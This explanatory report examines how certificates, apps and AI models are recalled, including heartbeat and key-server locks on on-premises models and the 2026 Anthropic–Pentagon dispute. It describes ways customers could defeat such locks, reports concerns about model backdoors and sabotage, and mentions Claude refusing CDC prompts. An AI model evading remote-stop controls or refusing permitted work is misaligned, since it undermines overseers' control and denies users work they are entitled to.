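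This was a reasonable decision, although it broke the rule. Nearly all of the certificates probably belonged to the right people, and Let's Encrypt had first dealt with the cases where there was evidence that the owner objected. The certificates' short lifetime made leniency possible. Leaving them alone would have been much harder to defend if they had been valid for two years.

### DigiCert's 24 hours

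DigiCert, a large commercial authority, had less choice about revoking certificates in July 2024. Some of its customers proved control of a domain by placing a random value in the domain's public records, and DigiCert's software was supposed to put an underscore in front of that value. For about five years, one part of the system could leave the underscore out. In *DigiCert*, the company's report on the fault, Rowley counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. The real number was probably lower, but DigiCert had not recorded which values had the underscore, so it had to include them all.

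DigiCert told the public that the risk was practically negligible. A critic replied in the same thread that the underscore protects services that let anyone create an address under their domain but reserve names beginning with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger could potentially have obtained a certificate for such a service. Faults in checking who controls a domain fall under the 24-hour rule, and DigiCert at first said that it expected no delay.

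| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert publishes a preliminary report |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It has a list of the certificates and tells customers they have 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to block the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours |
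| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert reports all the web certificates revoked |

The times come from a separate report on the delay (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*). DigiCert counted the time from when it had the list, while critics thought it should have counted from when it learned of the fault. Compiling the list and contacting customers had taken 20 hours, partly because the only team with access to the data wasn't readily available.

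Alegeus got its court order about an hour after filing, before DigiCert could respond. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but the judge did not have to consult those terms before granting the order. The order covered a single certificate. After DigiCert made an exception for one customer, many others asked for the same. DigiCert (2024) said that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting essential services. Its staff tried to separate the urgent cases from the ordinary ones, fell behind, and gave every customer who hadn't finished replacing certificates until 3 August.

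Many customers had missed the warning. Some took the email for a phishing attempt, and others said they never received it. DigiCert also put a banner in its management system, but not everyone logged in that week. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, although even some with automatic systems could not replace theirs within 24 hours.

One participant in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have cut off the hospitals and telephone networks that DigiCert was trying to protect. An AI developer would face the same choice, because a warning that gives customers time to change models also gives them time to go to court.

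### The deadlines today

The 24-hour rule survived, and Zurfluh (2026), in *Certificate Revocation*, described it as still in force in August 2026. The deadline depends on the fault, as set out in *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*:

| Fault | Deadline for revocation |
|---|---|
| Stolen private key, unauthorised request, or unreliable check of who controls the domain | 24 hours |
| Misuse, false information, breach of the customer's agreement, or a certificate issued against the rules | 5 days, and preferably 24 hours |
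| Any fault in a short-lived certificate | None; the authority may let it expire |

Certificate authorities must also have a plan for revoking many certificates at once, and test it every year. Ben Wilson of Mozilla proposed this in July 2025, in *Discussion Period* (Wilson, 2025), and it became compulsory that December. A plan doesn't guarantee that an authority will meet the revocation deadline. In October 2025, the Chinese authority SHECA (2025) reported a late revocation affecting 6,920 certificates, of which 1,391 were still valid, and said it was strictly following its plan.

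The industry is now relying more on expiry. The maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple proposed the 47-day limit, and heise online's *47 days* attributes the change partly to revocation lists and online checks that scale badly. A shorter lifetime limits how long a bad certificate can remain valid if every other method fails. It also forces customers to automate replacement, which should make a sudden revocation less disruptive.

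### Books and apps on people's own devices

Amazon, Google and Apple each control both the store and much of the software on the device so, unlike a certificate authority, they don't need another company's browser to carry out their decisions.

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had sold them through Amazon's shop did not hold the US rights. Amazon removed the books from customers' accounts and refunded the price. The copies disappeared when the Kindles connected to Amazon's wireless service, before most owners knew anything was wrong.

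Amazon's deletion of the books worked very well technically, but customers were furious at losing harmless books they had paid for. A high-school student sued because his notes on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* no longer had a text to refer to. Within about a week, Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Amazon later offered to restore the books along with any notes. To settle the lawsuit, it agreed not to delete books from Kindles in the United States except in a few situations, such as a refund, a court order or the need to remove harmful code.

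Google met much less resistance when it removed malicious Android apps in March 2011. Attackers had put more than 50 infected apps, known as DroidDream, in its official shop, and news reports estimated that about 260,000 phones were affected. Google removed the apps from the shop within minutes of learning about them. About four days later, it announced that it was remotely deleting them from people's phones.

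DroidDream exploited flaws in Android to take control of the phone and could install other software, so deleting the apps was not enough. Google also sent the phones a tool to undo the damage. Google could not fix the flaws this way, because most owners depended on phone makers and mobile networks for system updates. Its records also covered only its own shop, and attackers soon put an infected imitation of the clean-up tool on an unofficial Chinese app market.

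Apple can disable an app without deleting it. Developers sign their apps with certificates that Apple issues, and an iPhone won't open an app if it detects that Apple has revoked the app's certificate. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had for distributing apps to its own staff. Facebook had also used it to give outsiders, including teenagers, an app that paid them for data about how they used their phones. Apple revoked the certificate within about a day of a press report.

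The same certificate covered Facebook's other internal apps, so staff lost unreleased versions of its products and the apps they used for company transport and lunch menus. Apple restored Facebook's access the next day. It also revoked Google's certificate that week over a similar app, and restored it within hours. Few people defended what Facebook had done, but commentators noticed how much power Apple had over another company's daily work.

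On 12 November 2020, Apple's server for checking developers' certificates became very slow, and Mac apps across the world took minutes to open or froze. Macs with no internet connection opened apps normally because the check was soft-fail, meaning that it let an app open if the server could not be reached. Macs that were online waited a long time for the slow server to respond. Apple promised better protection against server failures and a way for users to opt out of the checks.

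### Four conditions for a recall

For a recall to work, the device must check whether it may go on using the item, and something must enforce the answer. The company must also know which copies to stop, and the people who depend on them must be able to bear the loss. One of these conditions failed in each case:

| Case | Condition that failed | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations missing from Chrome's list | The device must check | Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage |
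| Soft-fail browser under attack | The check must be enforced | Browser makers sent out lists in advance |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | The list must be complete | Browser makers rejected the whole authority |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | The harm must be bearable | It let about 1.34 million certificates expire |
| DigiCert, 2024 | The harm must be bearable | It extended 24 hours to 120 |
| Kindle, 2009 | The harm must be bearable | Amazon apologised and restored the books |
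| DroidDream, 2011 | The list must be complete, since some copies came from other shops | Google could clean only the phones it could reach |
| Facebook, 2019 | The harm must be bearable, since one certificate covered harmless apps too | Apple restored access in a day |

More of these recalls were stopped or reversed because they harmed customers than because of any technical weakness. Companies reduced that harm by separating the dangerous copies from the rest, as Let's Encrypt did with its 445 urgent certificates, or by making the recall reversible, as Apple did. Certificate authorities can't make a revocation reversible because the CA/Browser Forum doesn't allow them to suspend certificates, so a certificate revoked by mistake has to be replaced. Anthropic and the cloud companies were better placed in June 2026 because they could switch Fable 5 back on.

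It is also hard to revoke every bad certificate without revoking good ones. DigiCert's revocation list included certificates that may have been sound because the company couldn't tell them apart from the faulty ones, and DigiNotar's customers lost good certificates along with the bad. A host with poor records of its fine-tuned models would likewise have to choose between stopping too many and missing some.

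### Where a model differs

A stolen certificate becomes useless once other people's browsers reject it, even if the thief keeps the file. A hosted model is similar, because the customer has only the model's name to put in a request, and the host can refuse the request.

Model weights on a customer's own machine run without anyone else having to accept them. They have no expiry date for the hardware to check, and they produce the same answers after the developer declares them withdrawn. Even if the developer published a perfect list of faulty models, a bank's server would keep running one of them unless the surrounding software had a check built in. The heartbeat on Google's Gemini servers is such a check. It is hard-fail, so a customer whose connection stays down loses the model even when nothing is wrong with it.

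## Sovereign clouds and copies on customers' own machines

Google can stop a Gemini server on a customer's premises through the server's heartbeat (a regular signal), but most companies that deliver models to customers' own machines have not published a technical way to stop those models afterwards. Sovereign clouds, which companies build to keep a service under the control of one country or region, can also make a foreign order harder to carry out.

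### Clouds for one jurisdiction

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and its first data centres are in the German state of Brandenburg. Amazon set up German companies to run it, and only staff who live in the EU control its daily operations, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The cloud has its own customer accounts, billing and domain-name servers. AWS designed it to keep working indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, so cutting it off from Amazon's American network would not stop a model running there.

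This cloud offers few models. At the start of November 2026, AWS's *Regional availability by models* listed Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite for it, but no version of Claude. Fröhlich and Söldner reported in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* in May that Amazon would add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, but Nova 2 Lite was still not listed in November. Another order like the one in June would not affect these customers, because the cloud does not offer them Claude.

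Amazon both develops and hosts the Nova models, so it needs no other company's agreement to withdraw them. But staff in the EU would have to carry out the withdrawal, and the managing directors must act in the interests of the German company. An advisory board, with at least two members independent of Amazon, has a similar duty. The directors would probably agree quickly if headquarters asked them to stop a dangerous model. They might resist a politically motivated order from the US government, although Amazon owns the company and could presumably replace them. For planned retirements, AWS follows its usual Bedrock policy.

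Core42, a cloud company in the United Arab Emirates, sells models from many developers through a catalogue called Compass. Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* explains that it retires models according to their providers' availability, after which requests for them return errors. The document doesn't show whose machines run each model, but the dates offer clues. Core42 retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, the same day as Anthropic, whereas Bedrock kept it until 14 October. Core42 plans to keep GPT-4.1 until April 2027, three months longer than OpenAI, and its name for another model ended in "Azure". Core42 may therefore be passing some requests to Anthropic and getting some of its OpenAI models from Microsoft. If so, a customer in Abu Dhabi with a local supplier could still lose a model because of an American company's decision.

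### Copies on the customer's premises

For a connected Gemini server, the customer buys a Dell machine with eight Nvidia graphics processors in a Google-certified configuration. A Google technician installs the software on site, and Google manages it from then on. SiliconANGLE (2025) described updates to Google's on-premises platform as "zero-touch". The customer owns the machine but should not be able to read the weights, because confidential virtual machines protect them while the model runs, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Google Cloud lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this service.

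Customers can also run Gemini on a server with no outside connection. In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale announced one that it can install in its own data centres or the customer's. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights stay in the machine's working memory and disappear when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down, records the violation, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. For a new version of Gemini, either the customer connects the machine to Google over a private line or Cirrascale replaces the server.

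These protections guard against theft, but they would not let Google stop a faulty model while the server was disconnected. According to Driggers, an ordinary power cut would also remove the model. Somebody would then have to load it again, which might give Google or Cirrascale a chance to refuse.

Mistral, a French developer, offers a version of its assistant Le Chat that runs entirely on the customer's systems, according to its page *Is Le Chat Enterprise only SaaS or can I deploy it*. Mistral relies on its contract to control these copies. Under terms introduced in March (Mistral AI, 2026), customers whose subscriptions limit their usage must report that usage every quarter. Mistral may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and can require the destruction of unauthorised copies. But it could not use this right to withdraw a faulty model from a customer who has paid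 for it, because that copy is authorised.

Mistral could change these terms with 30 days' notice, but a customer who objected to a harmful change could keep the old terms for up to a year. The terms do not provide for stopping the model remotely, though the main contract with a customer may add other rights. The terms also require customers to report any unauthorised access to the weights immediately, which suggests that a stolen copy would be usable.

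Cohere's customers run its containers on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines, and presumably download new versions the same way they downloaded the first. *Private Deployment* and Cohere's other setup guides don't mention encrypting the weights or checking the licence once a container is running, so a skilled administrator could probably copy the weights. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the containers also include fine-tuning software, so a customer could have made several altered versions of a model before Cohere discovered a fault in it.

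Cohere could not easily get a cloud company to find copies of its model on rented machines. AWS, for example, designed its servers so that its own staff can't access customers' work on them. AWS could shut down a server that Cohere identified, but it might not be able to search for the faulty model. Cohere avoids this problem in its managed service because it handles deployment and updates itself (Cohere, *Model Vault*).

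| Product | Who operates the machines | Can the customer read the weights? | How updates arrive | Published means of stopping the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS staff in the EU | No, unless the developer has published them | AWS installs them | AWS removes the model |
| Core42's Compass | Not stated; may vary by model | No, unless the developer has published them | Core42 changes its catalogue | Core42 returns errors |
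| Gemini, connected server | Customer maintains the hardware; Google manages the software | Google's design prevents it | Google installs them | Shutdown after 30 minutes without a heartbeat |
| Gemini, disconnected server | Cirrascale or the customer | Google's design prevents it | Private connection or a replacement server | None while disconnected |
| Mistral, self-hosted | Customer | Probably | Presumably the customer installs them | None in the on-premises terms |
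| Cohere container | Customer | Probably | Customer downloads a new container | None in the setup guides |

### Locking the weights

A developer can deliver a model and still keep a way to stop it by combining encryption with a protected processor. The customer receives the weights as an encrypted file, which is useless without a key. The customer's machine then has to earn the key:

1. The customer starts the developer's software in a protected part of the processor, where the machine's owner can't read the memory.
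2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. A verification service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it issues a signed result.
4. The software sends this result to the developer's key server, which returns the decryption key in a form that only the protected software can use.
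5. The software decrypts the weights and runs the model under a time-limited licence. Before the licence expires, the software must prove itself again to renew it.

Google Cloud calls the exchange in steps 3 and 4 the "passport model", because the software carries the verifier's result to whoever needs to see it. To recall the model, the developer sets the key server to stop renewing the model's licences. Each copy then stops when its licence runs out, even if the customer does nothing.

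Of the products in the table, only the connected Gemini server has a published mechanism close to this. Its heartbeat works like a licence that lasts half an hour. Cirrascale's disconnected server protects the weights in a similar way, but Driggers did not mention an expiry date.

Such a lock can fail in several ways, for example if the key server doesn't check everything it should. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Confidential Space, a Google service for running sensitive software in a protected environment, and advised customers to make their access rules explicitly check a particular statement in the proof. If a developer's key server skipped a check like this, it might release the weights to software the developer had never approved.

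The protection must also cover the graphics processors, which do most of a large model's calculations. The security company CENSUS tested this kind of protection on Google Cloud with Intel processors and Nvidia H100s. The basic protections worked as intended, but CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* also reports security shortcomings that need attention.

A customer who has the machine can attack its processor. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing key from an Intel processor with SGX, the technology that Google's server uses for its proof. Intel fixed that flaw, but anyone who extracted such a key today could make an unprotected computer pass the test and receive the weights in readable form. The customer could also try to keep a licence from expiring by setting the machine's clock back, so the software needs a source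 of time that the customer can't change. If any of these attacks exposed the weights, that copy would still work even if the key server later refused to release the key.

The lock can also stop a model by accident. Google requires its on-premises customers to subscribe to an Intel certification service and give Google the access keys. A fault in Intel's service could therefore interrupt a working model, as a lost connection can.

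### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts L hours and the software renews it every R hours, which resets the remaining time to L. If the developer revokes the model just after a renewal, the copy runs for another L hours, the longest possible time. If it does so just before the next renewal is due, the copy runs for another L − R hours, the shortest.

The same calculation shows how long an outage a customer can survive. In the worst case, the connection fails just before a renewal, when the licence has L − R hours left. With L = 72 and R = 24, a revoked copy keeps running for 48 to 72 hours, and a copy that has not been revoked survives any outage of up to 48 hours.

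| Licence length (L) | Renewed every (R) | A revoked copy runs for | Outage it always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23–24 hours | 23 hours |
| 49 hours | 1 hour | 48–49 hours | 48 hours |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48–72 hours | 48 hours |
| 72 hours | 1 hour | 71–72 hours | 71 hours |
| 168 hours | 24 hours | 144–168 hours | 144 hours |

A 49-hour licence renewed every hour would protect customers against a 48-hour outage, as would a 72-hour licence renewed daily, but with the shorter licence the last revoked copy would stop 23 hours sooner. More frequent renewal can't remove the delay altogether. If a hospital's copy must keep working for two days without a connection, the developer can't be sure of stopping it any sooner, because the software can't distinguish a refusal to renew from a lost connection.

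The developer can stop connected copies sooner by having the key server reply to renewal requests with an explicit order to stop. With hourly renewals and a 72-hour licence, a connected copy would stop within an hour, while a disconnected one could run for up to 72 hours. A customer who wanted to keep using the model could block the connection, much as an attacker can block a browser's revocation check, but the licence would still expire.

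Google chose to be able to stop the model quickly rather than keep it running through outages, so its connected server also shuts down if the customer loses its internet connection for an afternoon. A bank might accept this for a tool that summarises reports. A hospital that used the model in its emergency department would need a longer licence or a second model.

### Whether customers should accept a remote stop

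Many customers run a model locally so that nobody else can switch it off. They worry about ordinary outages, and also that a foreign government will force the developer to shut the model down. The June suspension made the second worry much more concrete in Europe. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said Europeans had long known they depended on American technology but had never felt what it was like to "face the kill switch", according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

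Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) pointed to earlier cut-offs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him in 2025. Neither case involved faulty software. The council also warned that putting the machines in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services, though it might help in negotiations with the US.

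The council said the June suspension applied to non-US users, although Anthropic had cut off Americans too. The council's argument still holds because the order was aimed at foreigners. If the US government had sent Google a similar letter about Gemini, Google might have had to withhold the heartbeat from servers in French banks, and owning the hardware would not have helped the banks.

The developer's case is that a faulty model can harm people who never chose to use it. If a bank's copy helped an employee attack other companies' computers, those companies would have no say in whether the bank kept running it. Customers can also be slow to act on a warning, as NHS organisations were before the WannaCry attack.

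Customers may also get better models if they accept the lock. When Google announced its on-premises plans in 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its latest models on-premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Google would probably be much less willing to put Gemini on a bank's server if the bank could copy the weights. A customer who refuses any remote control may therefore be limited to the models that developers will hand over without it.

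The developer could meet part of the customers' objection by giving up sole control of the key server. An independent organisation in the EU could hold the keys for European customers and refuse to renew licences only on agreed safety grounds. A US order to the developer would then not stop the European copies by itself. Amazon already has a German subsidiary to hold the web certificates for its sovereign cloud, though a subsidiary would protect customers less than an independent organisation. An independent organisation would want evidence before acting, however, and a model that was helping attackers would keep running while it decided.

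### Published weights

None of this works once a developer has published the weights in readable form. On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models that anyone could download. The team removed them within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to test them for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release. By then people had saved copies that Microsoft could not delete, and some put them back online.

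Some newer open models are very large, but they can still be copied. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, according to AWS's *Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 family now available first on* (2025). At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 1.35 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model takes expensive hardware, but a company can rent that by the hour.

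Companies that host open models add further copies. In February 2026, Amazon added six to Bedrock at once, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Each host can stop offering a model, as Core42 did when it retired a version of DeepSeek R1 in July 2026, but AWS still listed an R1 model for Bedrock in November. If DeepSeek found a dangerous fault, it could ask every well-known host to remove the model, and many might agree, but an attacker with a saved copy could still run it on a rented server.

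A developer can still publish a warning and a repaired version. This would help a company that had built a product on the faulty model in good faith, if it saw the warning and had time to test the replacement. An attacker would keep the old file, and if the repair removed an ability the attacker wanted, the warning would confirm that the old file still had it.

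## Models inside classified and air-gapped networks

A developer has no connection to a model on an air-gapped military network, so the government that runs the network decides when to stop or replace it. Much of the public evidence about how this works comes from two 2026 lawsuits in which Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

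### How a model gets in

The government has to approve both the company and the service. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In June 2025, the government authorised Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work. Those standards don't cover classified information, so a classified network needs further approval.

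Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no other part in deploying it. The cloud provider is Amazon Web Services, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. Someone then has to move the weights into the isolated network, perhaps on a drive, as is done for Google's air-gapped cloud.

Before anyone uses the model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its answers. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare the results with those of other models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.

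An approved model doesn't change after it arrives. Anthropic can't patch it the way Microsoft patches Windows. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it entirely, and the new model has to pass the same tests and get its own approval.

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified systems in late 2024, and for some time Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Staff have used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help draft battle plans, but Claude could not fire a weapon.

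It is harder to tell which other models run on these networks. OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after the Pentagon cancelled an Anthropic contract worth up to $200 million, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, but the reports cited in court didn't specify the network. Google sells Gemini for servers with no outside connection, but that doesn't prove any agency runs it on a classified network.

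### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, after the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also raised the possibility of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

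Michael was partly reacting to a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The question made Michael seriously doubt that Anthropic could be trusted not to make Claude "stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

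Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, denied in a sworn statement that the company had a back door or remote "kill switch". He wrote that its staff could not see what military users typed or log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model, and that Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved it.

Anthropic has more control over the commercial version of Claude than over Claude Gov, because the commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's restrictions on how the Pentagon uses Claude are therefore only contractual, and Anthropic could neither detect nor stop an officer who broke them.

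Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could interfere. But the Pentagon and its contractors, who run these systems, could have produced evidence of a back door and didn't. By August, the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere. According to the California court, it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. The Pentagon can test for this, and the court noted that nothing in the official record explained why testing would be inadequate. Testing has limits, since a model can behave well on every prompt the evaluators try and badly on one they didn't think of, but the same limits apply to models from OpenAI and Google.

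### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
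| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Stages of a product's life covered | Design to maintenance | Design to maintenance, plus disposal and retirement |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly. The government's behaviour undermined its claim to fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if Claude was dangerous to the military. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

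The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on Anthropic's influence over Claude through training and did not find that Anthropic could switch off a running model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had suggested at the hearing in May setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

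Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case in 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought it unrealistic for the Pentagon to avoid new restrictions by keeping a model it had already tested. The court wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon needs new versions, and each one gives Anthropic another chance to decide what Claude will refuse. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends on the company's actions,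 not its motives.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", meant something deceptive and subversive, and that Congress did not have in mind a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that a developer has great influence over its next model. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differs from its competitors in having refused to accept the Pentagon's contract term. As Anthropic pointed out in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon was always free to buy from someone else.

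The ruling could also affect a developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons. The 2018 law covers manipulating a product's "retirement" to deny its use. On the majority's reading, good motives would not matter, so the Pentagon might argue that a developer became a supply-chain risk by ending support for a faulty model or replacing it with one that refused more requests. The court didn't have to decide such a case, and a developer that gave honest warning would have a better argument than one that just cut off supply.

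For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

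### How the government removed Claude

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the Pentagon and other agencies already using its products got six months to phase them out. The order became a large test of how quickly customers can withdraw a model without any action by the developer.

| Agency | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
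| General Services Administration | Announced the suspension of all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies | 27 February or soon after |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February or soon after |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | 28 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended its government version of Claude | 3 March |
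| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | By the end of that week |
| Department of Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Early March |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal from all systems and networks within 180 days | 5 March |

Civilian agencies could move quickly because many of their staff used Claude as a separate tool for drafting, summarising or coding. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewalls to block Anthropic's tools. The Department of Health and Human Services urged employees to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, according to TechRadar.

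Agencies that had built Claude into their own systems had more trouble. NASA had two chatbots based on Claude, including a pilot that helped staff edit documents and explain code. FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether NASA had a replacement model ready for either, though NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work the agency funded that used Anthropic's model.

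Pentagon staff had to remove Claude from each system separately. The order also covered defence contractors, who first had to find out where they had used Claude. Their trade associations told the California court that members had received no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

The 180 days ended at the start of September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon had finished removing Claude by then. On 25 September, more than three weeks after the deadline, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. This suggests that the removal was still under way, though one phrase in a news story is thin evidence.

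The lawsuits also complicated the process. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation under the first law, so civilian agencies could use Claude again. But she didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. In early September, after Judge Lin's final ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

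Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. The Pentagon probably considered it more dangerous to lose Claude at once, during active military operations, than to keep it for a while. It might make the same choice about a model with a real fault.

### Azure Government's schedule

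Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to US public bodies through Azure Government, a separate cloud. The service isn't a classified network, but its customers also get fewer models and less time to switch versions than commercial customers do.

Azure Government usually supports only one version of a model at a time. When a new version arrives, the old one stays available for 30 days, according to Microsoft. Commercial customers on the global service normally get about 90 days to test a replacement. An agency that needs several weeks to approve a new version would have little of its 30 days left to move its work.

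This rule would make a faulty version easier to remove, because Microsoft would have only one version to withdraw. But if a fault was discovered more than 30 days after an upgrade, agencies could not return to the previous version. They would have to move to a different model or wait for a repaired one.

Individual models can still last a long time. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 from Azure Government on 14 October 2027, a year after the commercial retirement date it listed in June. Even if Microsoft has since extended the commercial date to April 2027, as Synthflow's list suggests, the government version will last six months longer. OpenAI plans to retire the model from its own API in January 2027, so agencies could use it for nine months after that.

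GPT-4.1 will also outlast the newer GPT-5.1 on Azure Government, where Microsoft planned to retire GPT-5.1 in May 2027. One possible reason is that Microsoft chose GPT-4.1 as the government replacement for GPT-4o, which was due to retire on 1 October 2026. Without a later retirement date for GPT-4.1, agencies moving from GPT-4o might have had to migrate again almost immediately.

### When the developer finds a fault

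Suppose Anthropic discovered that a Claude model sometimes invented details when it summarised long intelligence reports. Anthropic could withdraw the model from the Claude API the same day. But if the Pentagon were running the same model on a classified network, Anthropic could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement.

Anthropic would struggle to judge how serious the problem was. It can't see the prompts or the monitor's risk scores, so it wouldn't know whether the fault had already affected a report that somebody relied on. Claude Gov also differs from the commercial models, so a fault in one might be absent from the other.

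The Pentagon could stop the model without Anthropic's help, because its own staff or cloud contractor could block access. Replacing the model would take much longer, because Anthropic would have to train a repaired model or offer an existing one, and the contractor and the Pentagon would have to test, approve, and install it. In the meantime, the Pentagon could use an older model that had already passed the tests, if it had kept one without the same fault.

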